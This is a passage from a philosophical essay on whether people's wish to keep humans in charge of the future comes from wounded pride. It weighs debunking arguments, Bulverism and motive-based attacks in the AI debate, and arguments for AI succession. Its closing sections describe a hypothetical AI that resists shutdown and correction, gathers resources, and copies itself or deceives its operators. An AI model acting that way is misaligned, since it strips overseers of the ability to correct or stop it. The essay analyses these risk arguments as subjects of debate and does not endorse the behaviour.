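People can also want human self-government without believing that human interests count for more, just as colonists can demand independence without thinking that their happiness matters more than that of people in the imperial capital. The charge of speciesism would be harder to answer if AI systems had interests and people denied them any say in decisions that affected them.

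Scott Alexander defends resistance by appealing to rights rather than loyalty. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the earth's resources. He thinks people would be justified in fighting back because they have rights to life, liberty and property. He compares them to Native Americans, who weren't racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. This is a good argument against a violent takeover, but it applies much less to a peaceful handover that people agree to.

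### Whether delaying AI favours humans

A version of the speciesism charge has come up among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them want to delay advanced AI because it might cause human extinction. They reason that extinction would destroy nearly all the value of the future, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long delay.

A critic of this reasoning contrasts AI with an asteroid. A large enough asteroid would end civilisation, but an AI that replaced humanity might build its own, full of beings whose lives were worth living. A strict utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally, has no automatic reason to prefer the human version. During a delay, people will also die of diseases that AI might have cured. The critic concludes that the usual case for delay depends on favouring the human species.

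The critic admits that utilitarians could justify delay in other ways, such as by showing that AI systems would feel nothing or would suffer terribly, but thinks effective altruists have seldom made those arguments in detail. When someone objected that an AI civilisation might be worth much less than ours, the critic replied that it might equally be worth much more, and that we have no evidence either way.

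That uncertainty is a better reason for delay than the critic allows. Replacing humanity would be irreversible. If nobody knows whether the replacement would be wonderful or worthless, a utilitarian has a reason to wait and find out, provided we would learn enough to justify the lives lost in the meantime. People who aren't utilitarians can add that killing everyone alive would be a terrible wrong whatever came afterwards. Neither reason depends on a preference for the human species.

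A person can therefore have an unfitting attitude and still support a sensible policy. A pharmacist might double-check every prescription an AI system fills, and do so only because she can't bear the idea that it is more careful than she is. If she catches even a few dangerous errors, the hospital has a good reason to keep the checks.

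## Whether a value that began in status-seeking can be justified

Imagine that psychologists proved that people want human beings to decide humanity's future because they care about humanity's rank. The experiments and surveys so far come nowhere near proving this, but a critic can still ask what would follow if it were true. The critic might argue like this:

1. Concern for status makes people think that human authorship of the future is valuable.
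2. Concern for status doesn't track what is valuable. It would make people think this whether or not human authorship had any value.
3. So the fact that people think it gives no reason to believe that human authorship is valuable.

This is a debunking argument. In *Debunking arguments*, Korman finds the same pattern in disputes about colour, free will, mathematics, religion and time, where philosophers criticise people's beliefs on the basis of what explains them.

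*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) examines the general form of a debunking argument, which has two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains a belief, and the epistemic premise is that this process is "off-track", meaning that it doesn't follow the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is off-track in this sense, and nobody should rely on it even when the temperature happens to be 20 degrees.

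The causal premise has to cover everything that produced the belief. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* points out that if people sometimes recognise good reasons, an explanation of their beliefs that omits those reasons is incomplete, as it would be for competent mathematical beliefs. A girl may learn arithmetic to beat her brother, yet believe that 7 × 8 = 56 because she worked it out. Pride might similarly get someone interested in AI authorship, and good reasons might then persuade them to oppose it.

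### Natural selection and the boat to Bermuda

Street (2006) uses evolution in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* to challenge realists, who hold that some things are valuable independently of anyone's attitudes. Almost everywhere, people think they have reason to survive, to look after their own children and to return favours. Ancestors who thought the opposite would have left few descendants. Street asks realists how natural selection relates to the independent truths they believe in.

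If natural selection shaped our values with no relation to what is truly valuable, people are like sailors who set out for Bermuda, let the wind and tides steer, and could arrive only by luck. A realist could answer that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise what was truly valuable. Street thinks it is simpler and better to say that parents who felt they had reason to protect their children had more surviving children, whether or not the feeling was correct. A critic of human authorship can argue in the same way that groups who wanted to stay in charge kept their land and food, whether or not self-government has any value in itself.

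Realists can reply that people can also correct their values by reflecting on them. Street answers that people can only judge some of their values by relying on others, and that natural selection has influenced those too, so their reflection is subject to the same distortion.

Her answer is much less convincing when the contamination comes from status-seeking, unless status-seeking has shaped all our values. People who suspect that pride produced their wish can check it against judgements that pride probably didn't produce. For example, most people think a court shouldn't appoint a guardian for a competent adult just because the guardian would manage the adult's money better.

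Street rejects realism about value, but she doesn't conclude that nothing is valuable. She thinks that what is valuable depends on people's attitudes, including those they would have after reflection. If she is right, there is no truth independent of all attitudes that the wish for human authorship could miss. Kahane notes that debunking arguments presuppose objectivism about values. A critic who isn't an objectivist would have to argue instead that people would give up the wish if they thought carefully about where it came from and what else they care about. Some people might be ashamed and give it up, while others might still want human authorship.

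### Nietzsche and the lambs

In *The Genealogy of Morals*, Nietzsche gives the best-known account of how values can have a discrediting origin. He imagined ancient nobles who called themselves good because they were powerful and happy, and called common people bad almost as an afterthought. The weak hated the nobles but couldn't act on their hatred, so they took an imaginary revenge by inventing new values. They called the nobles evil and themselves good. They described their inability to take revenge as forgiveness, and having to wait as patience. Philosophers call this festering hatred *ressentiment*.

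Nietzsche compares the weak to lambs who call birds of prey evil and conclude that whatever is least like a bird of prey must be good. He is not surprised that the lambs resent the birds, but he thinks the weak are passing off an inability as a merit.

An origin like this is damaging because it contradicts what people believe about their own values. If a woman thinks she forgives out of love, and then discovers that she forgives only because she is too weak to hit back, she can hardly admire her forgiveness in the same way. But Nietzsche's history is largely speculation, supported partly by guesses about the origins of words. He suggests, for example, that the Latin word for "good" first meant a warrior.

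*Ressentiment* could explain some reactions to AI. People who can't match a machine's reasoning might declare that slow, muddled thinking is nobler, as Nietzsche's lambs would. But it poorly explains why people refuse AI authorship. Nietzsche's weak turn to imaginary revenge because they have no power, and people today don't need to, since they still have the power to decide and can keep it. *Ressentiment* would be more likely after they had handed that power to AI.

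Nietzsche didn't think a bad origin refutes a morality. In *We Fearless Ones*, a late addition to *The Gay Science*, he wrote that learning that a morality grew from an error "would not as much as touch the problem of its value". He compared morality to a medicine, which helps or harms patients whatever they believe about it. He studied origins because people took the value of their morality for granted, and he thought that knowing its history would help them question it.

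He also warned against confusing the origin of a custom with its later use. He thought the procedure of punishment, for example, was older than the purposes people now give for it, such as deterrence. He suggested that trade gave people their first pride in being superior to other animals, because only they set prices, and also their first idea of justice, that everything has its price and can be paid for. If he was right, vanity and justice have the same source, which is hardly a reason to think less of justice.

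### Losing a reason without gaining an objection

In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, Srinivasan (2019) uses the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that a belief's origin generally settles whether the belief is true. She says the philosophers Ernest Nagel and Morris Cohen coined the term in 1934. Her example is the early Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who observed that people imagine gods with human bodies, and that horses would draw gods shaped like horses if they had hands. On her reading, he traces Greek religion to narcissism. His account makes the Greeks' beliefs look foolish, but the gods could still look human.

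The philosopher Hans Reichenbach insisted in 1938 that how someone came to a theory and whether the theory is justified are different questions. He apparently had a personal reason for insisting on this, since the Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his. He had lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and fled to Istanbul.

The origin of someone's belief does matter when the belief is used as evidence. If a friend recommends a restaurant and then turns out to own it, her recommendation no longer counts for much, though the food may still be excellent. An outbreak of food poisoning, by contrast, would be a reason to think that the restaurant is bad.

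The same distinction applies to human authorship. Someone might start with a credence of 0.5 that human authorship is valuable for its own sake, then notice that many people share the intuition that it is. At first they think this intuition would be four times as likely to be common if the value were real as if it weren't. Their odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a credence of 0.8. Then they learn that concern for status would have made the intuition just as common either way, so their credence returns to 0.5.

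| How much likelier the common intuition is if the value is real | Credence that the value is real |
|---|---|
| Intuition not yet considered | 0.5 |
| 4 times | 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 |
| 1.5 times, because status explains much of the intuition | 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 0.6 |
| No likelier, because status explains all of it | 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 |

Even a fully successful debunking argument only brings this person back to 0.5. To lower their credence further, a critic needs evidence that human authorship is not valuable, just as a diner needs evidence that the food is bad. If the person also has an independent reason that doubles the odds, they end at 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67. But these figures are correct only if their starting credence didn't already rely on the intuition. If it did, they counted the same evidence twice and should start again from a lower figure.

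It is also harder than it looks to show that a belief came from an unreliable process. Srinivasan imagines a critic who says that she is a feminist only because of her political education. She replies that she reflected on women's experiences with the help of feminist theory, rather than just believing what her teachers told her. The critic will answer that she can call this a better method only if she already assumes that feminism is true. Srinivasan thinks there is no neutral way to decide which description of her method is correct. Similarly, a critic may say that someone who resists AI authorship of the future wants whatever preserves humanity's rank, while that person says they have thought about what it is like to live under rulers nobody can remove.

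### Justice and envy

Freud's theory of the sense of justice has almost the same structure as the wounded-pride explanation. In the summary Rawls (1999) gives in *A Theory of Justice*, some members of a group jealously protect their advantages, and others enviously want to take them away. They all discover that this hostility hurts them, so they compromise by demanding equal treatment for everyone. Freud thought this happened in the nursery, among other places. He thought the desire for justice gets its energy from envy and jealousy, and that without them people would have little or no such desire. This is a stronger claim than that people often disguise envy as a concern for justice, which Rawls accepts.

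Rawls objects that Freud misdescribes the children's feelings. Envy is hostility to someone else's greater good even though that good takes nothing from us, and an envious person will accept a loss to narrow the gap. Resentment is a moral feeling, and people who express it must be prepared to show that someone has wronged them or that an institution is unjust. If two children have an equal claim to their parents' attention and one gets less, that child may feel resentment rather than envy.

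By this definition, people who hate AI because it writes better poems than they do are envious, but people who object to AI authorship of the future are not, because AI can gain the final say only if they lose it. Since people have that power now, a critic could more accurately accuse them of what Rawls calls grudgingness, which is wanting to keep others below oneself. Grudgingness turns into spite when people withhold benefits that they don't need and can't use. But people can use the power to decide their own future, so refusing to give it up needn't be spiteful.

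Rawls also replies that the principles of justice can be justified without appealing to envy. He imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing their position in it, and he stipulates that none of them is envious. He argues that they would still choose equal basic rights and allow economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst off. Envy may have led some people to demand equality, but others can reach the same principles without being envious. Rawls concedes that strict egalitarianism, which insists on equal shares of everything, might depend on envy.

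A defender of human authorship can try the same approach by imagining people who don't care about rank and have to choose rules for how groups treat one another, without knowing how clever or strong their own group will be. They might well decide that each group should have the final say over its own affairs, because a weak group would otherwise depend on the goodwill of stronger ones. They might also make an exception where outsiders could save a great many lives. The thought experiment gives people a reason for self-government that doesn't depend on pride, though it doesn't settle whether AI should govern.

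Rawls also suggests testing whether people sincerely hold the principles they cite by seeing whether they apply them in cases where they aren't involved or would lose. A man might say that people should govern themselves even if outsiders would govern them better. If he means it, he should let an island leave his country even if his country runs the island's hospitals better than the islanders would. If he thinks the islanders should obey his country's experts, and objects to expertise only when a machine has it, pride is a more likely explanation of his view. Passing the test would show that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong.

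Nietzsche had already rejected a theory like Freud's. The philosopher Eugen Dühring derived justice from resentment, but Nietzsche replied that law began when the powerful stopped injured people from taking revenge. On this account, people developed justice partly to control resentment.

### Origins that support a value

Some accounts of a value's origins make the value look better, and Bernard Williams called these vindicatory genealogies. Edward Craig gave an influential example in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), where he asked why people have the concept of knowledge. He imagined a simple community whose members need accurate information and have to work out whom to ask. They say that someone knows something in order to "flag good informants", as Kusch and McKenna put it in *The Genealogy of Relativism and Absolutism*. Since we still need good informants, we have a reason to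 keep the concept. Kusch and McKenna defend Craig's method against seven objections in *The genealogical method in epistemology* (2018).

Williams told a similar story about honesty in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). People in a simple society have to share information, so they need one another to be accurate and sincere. But anyone who valued sincerity only for its benefits would lie whenever lying benefited them more, and nobody could trust them. People therefore get the full benefit of sincerity only if they value it for its own sake. Matthieu Queloz calls such stories pragmatic genealogies in *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021), and he uses the term self-effacing functionality for the way a value like sincerity is useful only because people don't hold it for its usefulness.

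We can give a similar genealogy for human authorship. Several villages share a lake, and the largest and best informed offers to manage everybody's fishing. Some villages agree. Others care too much about their standing to take orders from a neighbour, so they listen to its advice but make their own decisions. Years later the large village misjudges the number of fish, or starts keeping the best waters for itself. The proud villages can immediately change how they fish, while the others need the large village's permission.

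As an invented example, suppose the large village gets 90% of its decisions right, but its mistakes last ten years because nobody can overrule it. A proud village gets only 80% right but corrects its mistakes after two years. Each decision by the large village causes an average of 0.1 × 10 = 1 year of bad policy, compared with 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 years for a proud village. The proud villages do better even though they make twice as many mistakes.

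Pride is useful for the same reason Williams gave for sincerity. A village that cared only about its catch would judge each offer separately and probably accept it, because each would look good at the time. It might give up all its power this way without deciding to. A village that valued running its own affairs for their own sake would refuse even when it couldn't say what might go wrong.

This story shows only how concern for standing could have been useful. Boehm described hunter-gatherers who join forces against anyone trying to dominate them, which suggests that something like it may have happened. But someone could just as easily tell a story in which pride led the villages to ignore good advice or attack their neighbours.

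### Useful then and useful now

Even if concern for standing once protected people, it may no longer do so. If the lake's manager got 97% of its decisions right, it would cause on average only 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 years of bad policy per decision, and the villages would be better off obeying it. Likewise, people in the hard case don't need to keep power to protect themselves.

People may still need human authorship in the real world, where an AI that seems fully aligned might not be. Someone who refuses a handover for this reason is treating human authorship as insurance, and should want less of it as the evidence of safety improves.

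People may also have found other reasons to value self-government since it first became useful. Perhaps our ancestors made friends for protection, but people in safe cities still have good reason to value their friends. *Vindicating reasons* argues that some reasons for valuing a thing may not be available to people who don't already value it, so a genealogy that appeals only to reasons anyone could accept will leave those reasons out. A woman who has helped run her town for twenty years may see something worthwhile in self-government that an outsider doesn't. An aristocrat could say the same about duelling, though, so people also need to check such reasons against their other values.

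A vindicatory genealogy can't show that human authorship would be valuable regardless of what people needed or cared about. Kusch and McKenna similarly think that genealogies most naturally support anti-realism about norms of knowledge, the view that these norms don't exist independently of us.

### What the value does in the world

Srinivasan suggests that people who study the origins of an idea should also ask what the idea does and whose power it supports. She discusses the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that talk of human rights has helped Western countries justify intervening elsewhere, and has let inequality grow because it focuses on whether people have enough. On her reading, this usefulness to the powerful helps explain why talk of human rights has been so successful, though human rights might still be genuine.

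Whether the wish for human authorship can be justified depends on which version of it people want. If they want everybody to have a say, the value restrains the people who own AI systems as well as the systems, but if they only want someone human to be in charge, a dictator or a handful of executives could satisfy them. Someone who cares only about the rank of the species should be content with the dictator, because the dictator is human. Evidence that people want human authorship for the sake of status would therefore be a reason to worry about what they might accept in its name, though it wouldn't show that human authorship has no value.

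Some people may also have learned something true through wounded pride. Srinivasan argues that anyone who keeps a belief after learning of its accidental origin must think they were lucky that history led them to the truth. Powerful groups have often used the idea that they were lucky in this way to justify ruling others. She is more sympathetic when dominated people say their position lets them see what others miss. People from former colonies may know from experience what is wrong with letting capable outsiders decide everything, and humiliation may be part of how they learned it.

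### Whether the argument proves too much

Status-seeking has also motivated many things that people rightly value. If that origin were enough to discredit something, much of science, art and charity would be worthless. Newton and Leibniz's supporters quarrelled bitterly over who had invented calculus first, but engineers still rely on it. Rich donors pay for hospital wings that carry their names, and patients still benefit from them. Rawls writes of "emulative envy", in which seeing others succeed moves us to achieve similar things in ways that benefit society.

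A critic can answer that people have independent ways to check these things. Engineers can see whether a bridge stands, and doctors can count the patients who recover. This answer is sound but limited, and it means that defenders of human authorship should also offer independent reasons, such as the power to correct mistakes.

But these checks show only that calculus and hospitals are useful. Many people also think knowledge is valuable for its own sake, and would want to know how the universe began even if they could do nothing with the answer. Practical tests can't confirm that belief. If status-seeking among scholars helped spread it, the critic's argument applies to it as much as to human authorship.

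Debunking arguments also apply to the critic's own values. Someone who supports AI authorship because it would prevent suffering relies on the belief that suffering is bad, and natural selection would probably have given people that belief whether or not it was true. Kahane argues that philosophers can't consistently use debunking arguments against a few chosen values while ignoring the parallel argument against all of them. He thinks that if such arguments work at all, they lead to a radical revision of what people value.

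The principles behind debunking arguments also have accidental origins. One such principle is that people don't know something if the way they came to believe it could easily have misled them. Srinivasan remarks that philosophers are much more likely to accept this principle if they trained at Oxford in recent years. If accidental origins make beliefs unjustified, critics shouldn't trust the principle their own argument depends on.

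A more modest version of the argument avoids these problems because it applies to particular people. Suppose a man wants human authorship only because it feels important, and he notices that the feeling disappears when nobody is comparing people with machines. He has good evidence that the comparison was producing the feeling, so he should stop treating the feeling as a sign that human authorship matters. His neighbour, who wants to be able to vote out whoever closes the local hospital, has no need to change her mind, because her reason doesn't depend on that feeling.

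## How people in the AI debate explain away each other's views

In public arguments about AI, people often attribute each other's views to personal motives. They have traced worry about AI to macho psychology and to greed, and enthusiasm for superior AI to narcissism. But nobody can tell whether a motive such as pride shaped someone's opinion without evidence about that person.

### Four explanations of why people worry

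The best-known example is an argument about AI between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015. According to *Should The Future Be Human?*, Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to digital life, and Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human". Musk repeated the story, which Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls "oft-told", in court in April 2026, when he was suing OpenAI, which he had co-founded. He told the jury that the company existed because of Page's insult, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* adds that, by Musk's account, Page thought it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans, so long as AI survived.

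Page seems to have been arguing about what is valuable. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in his book *Life 3.0* that Page passionately defended digital life as "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. On that view, calling Musk a "speciesist" was a moral objection, and Musk could accept the label and deny that speciesism is wrong. The label would explain away his view only if Page used it to dismiss the danger, since whether AI could kill everyone doesn't depend on whom Musk prefers.

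In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) wrote that "AI dystopias project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." He found it telling that many techno-prophets never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng argued that some companies stoke fear so that governments will burden their competitors. Some entrepreneurs, he wrote, use it to excite investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. He added that other people enjoy the attention or the chance to "play savior", and that once they have made a few alarming statements, the wish to stay consistent can push them to make more.

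Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, from a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David Price. Lanier said that some AI researchers distrust other people's judgement about AI because they think a "reprehensible mind virus" makes those people side with humanity. He had also heard at AI conferences that having children makes people too committed to the human species. He thought few people believed this but that they had great influence. He didn't name them, so readers can't check whether he described their view fairly.

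These four explanations blame partiality, a mistaken picture of intelligence, personal gain and misplaced loyalty. None of them involves wounded pride. Four famous cases can't show how often people blame pride, but they do show that people use several other explanations too.

At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, accused Musk of something like wounded pride, telling the jury that he had "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle. But this was about Musk's standing among other founders, and someone can resent a former partner's success without minding that a machine is cleverer than they are.

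### Arguments for succession that don't depend on motives

Some people who welcome AI successors defend their view without explaining away anybody else's. Richard Sutton, who won computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
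2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will take over from humanity as it is now. Someone could accept this prediction and still think the result terrible. To show that people should welcome it, Sutton also makes a claim about value. Plants, animals and people reproduce without understanding how they work, whereas designers can understand an AI and improve it. He thinks the change from reproduction to design is one of the great stages of the universe, along with the formation of stars, planets and life, and that people should be proud of bringing it about.

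Patel replied that kinship with our successors isn't enough, since the Nazis were human and we would still worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton himself said that change should be voluntary. If that applies to succession, the polls in which most Americans rejected a world run by superintelligent AI are a reason not to hand over power now.

Sutton warned against a "feeling of entitlement", the attitude that humans were here first and so things should always go well for them. That remark comes close to the wounded-pride explanation, but the strength of his argument doesn't depend on whether anyone feels entitled.

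The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella says that AI developers should aim to create a "worthy successor" to humanity. He thinks it absurd that creatures with opposable thumbs should be the centre of all moral value until the end of the universe. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, objects that people like Faggella treat humanity as expendable but still give it a special cosmic role, as the stepping stone to something better. The two ideas don't really conflict, because humanity could be needed to create its successor and expendable afterwards.

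### Bulverism

In 1941 C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining why he holds his view. Lewis's essay, reproduced on the website Fish Eaters, names the habit after an imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver. When Bulver was five, he heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he didn't need to refute an opponent's argument.

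Lewis compares this to a dispute about a bank balance. If a man thinks he has a lot of money in the bank, a friend who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sums. The man's wishes are irrelevant if the sums are right, though they may help explain the mistake if the sums are wrong. Bulverism is worse than the genetic fallacy, because the Bulverist assumes from the start that a belief is false, without even trying to infer this from where it came from.

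The mind-virus theory, as Lanier reports it, is a clear example of explaining away a view. Its supporters think a mind virus makes people favour humans "when clearly what we should do is get out of the way". They say "clearly" instead of giving an argument. Having assumed their conclusion, they only have to explain why everyone else has missed it, and calling the opposing view a virus implies that people don't hold it for reasons.

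A mother may want humans to stay in charge so that her daughter has a say in the world she will live in. That is still a reason, even if having a daughter led her to think of it. Someone could just as easily claim that researchers without children care too little about humanity because they have less at stake in its future. Explaining either view by whether the person has children doesn't show who should decide.

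The researchers may have had an argument that Lanier left out. Price reports that people in this camp think biological consciousness is worth no more than digital consciousness. If an AI is conscious, that would be a reason to take its interests seriously, but it doesn't follow that humans should get out of the way, since two equally valuable people can each run their own lives.

Pinker did much better by Lewis's standard, because he gave reasons for thinking the fear was mistaken. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and that it doesn't supply the goal. A very intelligent machine therefore needn't want to depose its masters. In his view, people who expect it to are projecting onto it a drive that natural selection gave to some male primates.

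The usual argument for AI risk already separates intelligence from goals. It relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to pursue certain other goals as means to it. An AI whose only goal is to prove theorems can't prove any more if someone switches it off, and can prove more if it gets more computers. It might therefore resist its operators without any desire to dominate them. One commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* was sad to see Pinker debate the subject for years without showing that he knew this idea.

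Pinker also argued that engineers would have plenty of time to build in safeguards, since progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". That claim about progress has aged badly, since mathematicians lost first place to AI in 2026. He may still be right that some people fear AI because they imagine it as an ambitious man, but their mistake wouldn't be a flaw in the argument he set out to answer.

Ng takes it for granted that the dangers are unrealistic and spends most of his letter on why people believe in them. But he admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and he thinks that "arguments based on substantive issues ultimately carry the most weight". He also declares his strong support for open-source AI, which regulation might restrict. In any case, the incentives he lists can explain only a small part of public opinion. For example, a nurse who tells a pollster that humans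 should stay in charge is not trying to excite investors.

### The same treatment for AI's admirers

Thomas Fuchs, a German psychiatrist and philosopher, turns the charge of narcissism against people who build or welcome superior AI. In *Narcissistic Depressive Technoscience*, published in The New Atlantis, he argues that people once saw their worth reflected in the eyes of God. Having lost that, they feel empty and try to make up for it with knowledge and power. They now look for their reflection in intelligent machines, as Narcissus did in the water.

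According to Fuchs, people are proud of creating a new species, but the more they admire it, the more inadequate they feel beside it, and they end up thinking that humanity should make way for something better. He borrows the term "Promethean shame" from the philosopher Günther Anders, who used it in 1956 for the shame people feel before their own superior machines.

Fuchs calls this "collective narcissism", by which he means an inner emptiness that people cover with a grand image of themselves. The psychologists' questionnaire measures resentment instead. Fuchs does not measure this emptiness. He takes his evidence from myth, philosophy and the writings of a few futurists, and part of his history relies on the doubtful story that people suffered when they learned that they did not live at the centre of the universe.

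Like Pinker, Fuchs argues against the view he is diagnosing. He says only a living body can feel anything, so a machine that talks about fear is merely simulating it. That is a serious position in the philosophy of mind, though many philosophers reject it. He also says AI isn't superior to people at all because it can do only narrowly defined tasks, which was already a risky claim in 2024 and is plainly wrong now. People may therefore think AI will surpass them simply because they have noticed what it can do.

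Price offers a more modest explanation of the same people's views, which is that they dislike the human body and regard it as slow, fragile and due for replacement. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host, in one guest's paraphrase, marvelled that his generation would be the last to need biological reproduction. That remark may reflect a distaste for the body, but the host may also just have wanted to live for ever.

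### Why matching diagnoses cancel out

Lewis called Bulverism "a truly democratic game" because everyone can play it. An atheist can say that comfortable clergymen had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in heaven. Lewis replies that modern people have every reason to hope that nobody will punish them after death. Both suspicions may be correct, but neither helps settle whether God exists.

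Suppose someone can't decide whether a handover to AI would be good, and hears two equally well-informed experts disagree about it. She thinks experts are three times as likely to hold a view if it is correct as if it isn't. The two opinions balance, so her odds are 3:3, or even.

| What she learns | Weight of the expert in favour | Weight of the expert against | Her credence that a handover is good |
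|---|---|---|---|
| Only their opinions | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| The opponent is protecting his pride | 3 | 1.5 | 67% |
| The supporter is also vain about creating a new species | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| The supporter's vanity is only a rumour | 2.5 | 1.5 | 62.5% |

Hearing about the opponent's pride makes her favour a handover, but equally good evidence of the supporter's vanity returns her to her original view. In the last row, the evidence about the supporter is weaker, so the two diagnoses don't fully cancel out. An argument about motives can therefore help one side only if that side has better evidence than the other.

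Neither side currently has much evidence for its explanation of the other's views. People who blame wounded pride can cite experiments such as Wang's, in which a threat to human identity made people more averse to AI. Fuchs cites no experiments on AI's admirers. This advantage is slight, though, because Wang studied whether people would adopt AI, not whether they would let it govern. Financial motives are easier to check because companies leave records of their investments and lobbying. These records can show a good deal about an executive's motives, but almost nothing about why millions of other people agree with him.

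### When a motive is relevant

Motives matter when people have to take someone's word for something. The jurors in Oakland hadn't heard what Page said in 2015, so they had good reason to consider what Musk stood to gain. He was seeking more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, and his story about Page made him look like the founder who cared about humanity. Tegmark's book, published years before the lawsuit, supports the claim that Page welcomed digital life, but the claim that Page said human extinction would be fine depends much more on Musk's word.

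AI companies often ask for the same kind of trust. If a company says its unreleased model is safe and nobody outside can examine it, the company's wish to sell the model matters. That wish matters much less once independent testers can repeat the company's tests.

It is also reasonable to ask about people's motives when their view has already been shown to be wrong. Anyone who still insists that AI can't prove an important theorem is wrong, and the reason may be pride, or they may not have heard that it has done so. Turing's "heads in the sand" diagnosis was fair to anyone whose only reason for denying that machines could think was that they found the idea dreadful.

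People can also examine their own motives, using evidence that nobody else has. A man who opposes AI authorship might notice that he feels deflated when a chatbot does something brilliant, and ask whether he would object as strongly to a dull program with the same powers. An engineer who longs for AI to take over could ask whether she would want it as much if a rival company had built it.

Ng also says that understanding people's motives helps him to empathise with them and predict what they will do, even when he disagrees with them. A government planning a referendum on AI would want to know why people might vote no, but knowing their reasons wouldn't show whether they were right.

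### The case for AI risk without pride

The main technical argument that AI might destroy humanity doesn't depend on anyone's pride. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI to do, as King Midas found when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.
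2. Whatever its final goal, an AI is likely to seek things that help with almost any goal, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.
3. An AI that can improve itself might quickly become far more intelligent than people.
4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it may resist.
5. If it is far more intelligent than they are, it will probably win.

Each of the five steps can be disputed, but none is a claim that humans are special or deserve to rank first, so a person who thought very little of humanity could accept them all. The argument also requires AI to become superior to people, which someone with wounded pride would want to deny.

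Swoboda and colleagues then examine three popular replies. They deliberately assess the arguments rather than the people who make them, which is the opposite of Bulverism.

One reply is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Some supporters of this reply also suggest a motive. The researcher Timnit Gebru, for example, views such talk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues answer that attention isn't a fixed quantity, and that interest in current harms has held steady or grown while people worried about extinction. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, which the distraction theory would not predict. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs.

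Another reply is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, ignorant or malicious, so we should work on those failings and not on stories about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues object that several research groups could each act sensibly and still create a danger together. A defender could call this a human failing too, but if every disaster counts as a human failing, the reply no longer helps us decide which dangers to study.

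The third reply is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. They can refuse to build it, keep it away from weapons or turn it off. Pinker has made a version of this argument as well. Swoboda and colleagues think the later chances are worth little, because a superintelligent AI could copy itself or deceive its operators before anyone acted. The best chance comes before anyone builds it, but people then have to recognise the danger and agree to hold back. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory paused.

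Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for that institute. A Bulverist could dismiss the paper for that reason alone. His job is a reason to check its factual claims carefully, but readers can judge the logic for themselves. One weakness is that the paper argues against the later chances largely by assuming that a superintelligent AI could do almost anything. Refuting three popular replies also doesn't prove the original argument, since there may be better replies.

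Even a perfect argument for AI risk would not explain why someone refuses AI authorship of the future even when the AI is safe. The way to find out is to ask for that person's reasons and see whether they hold up before guessing that the cause is pride.
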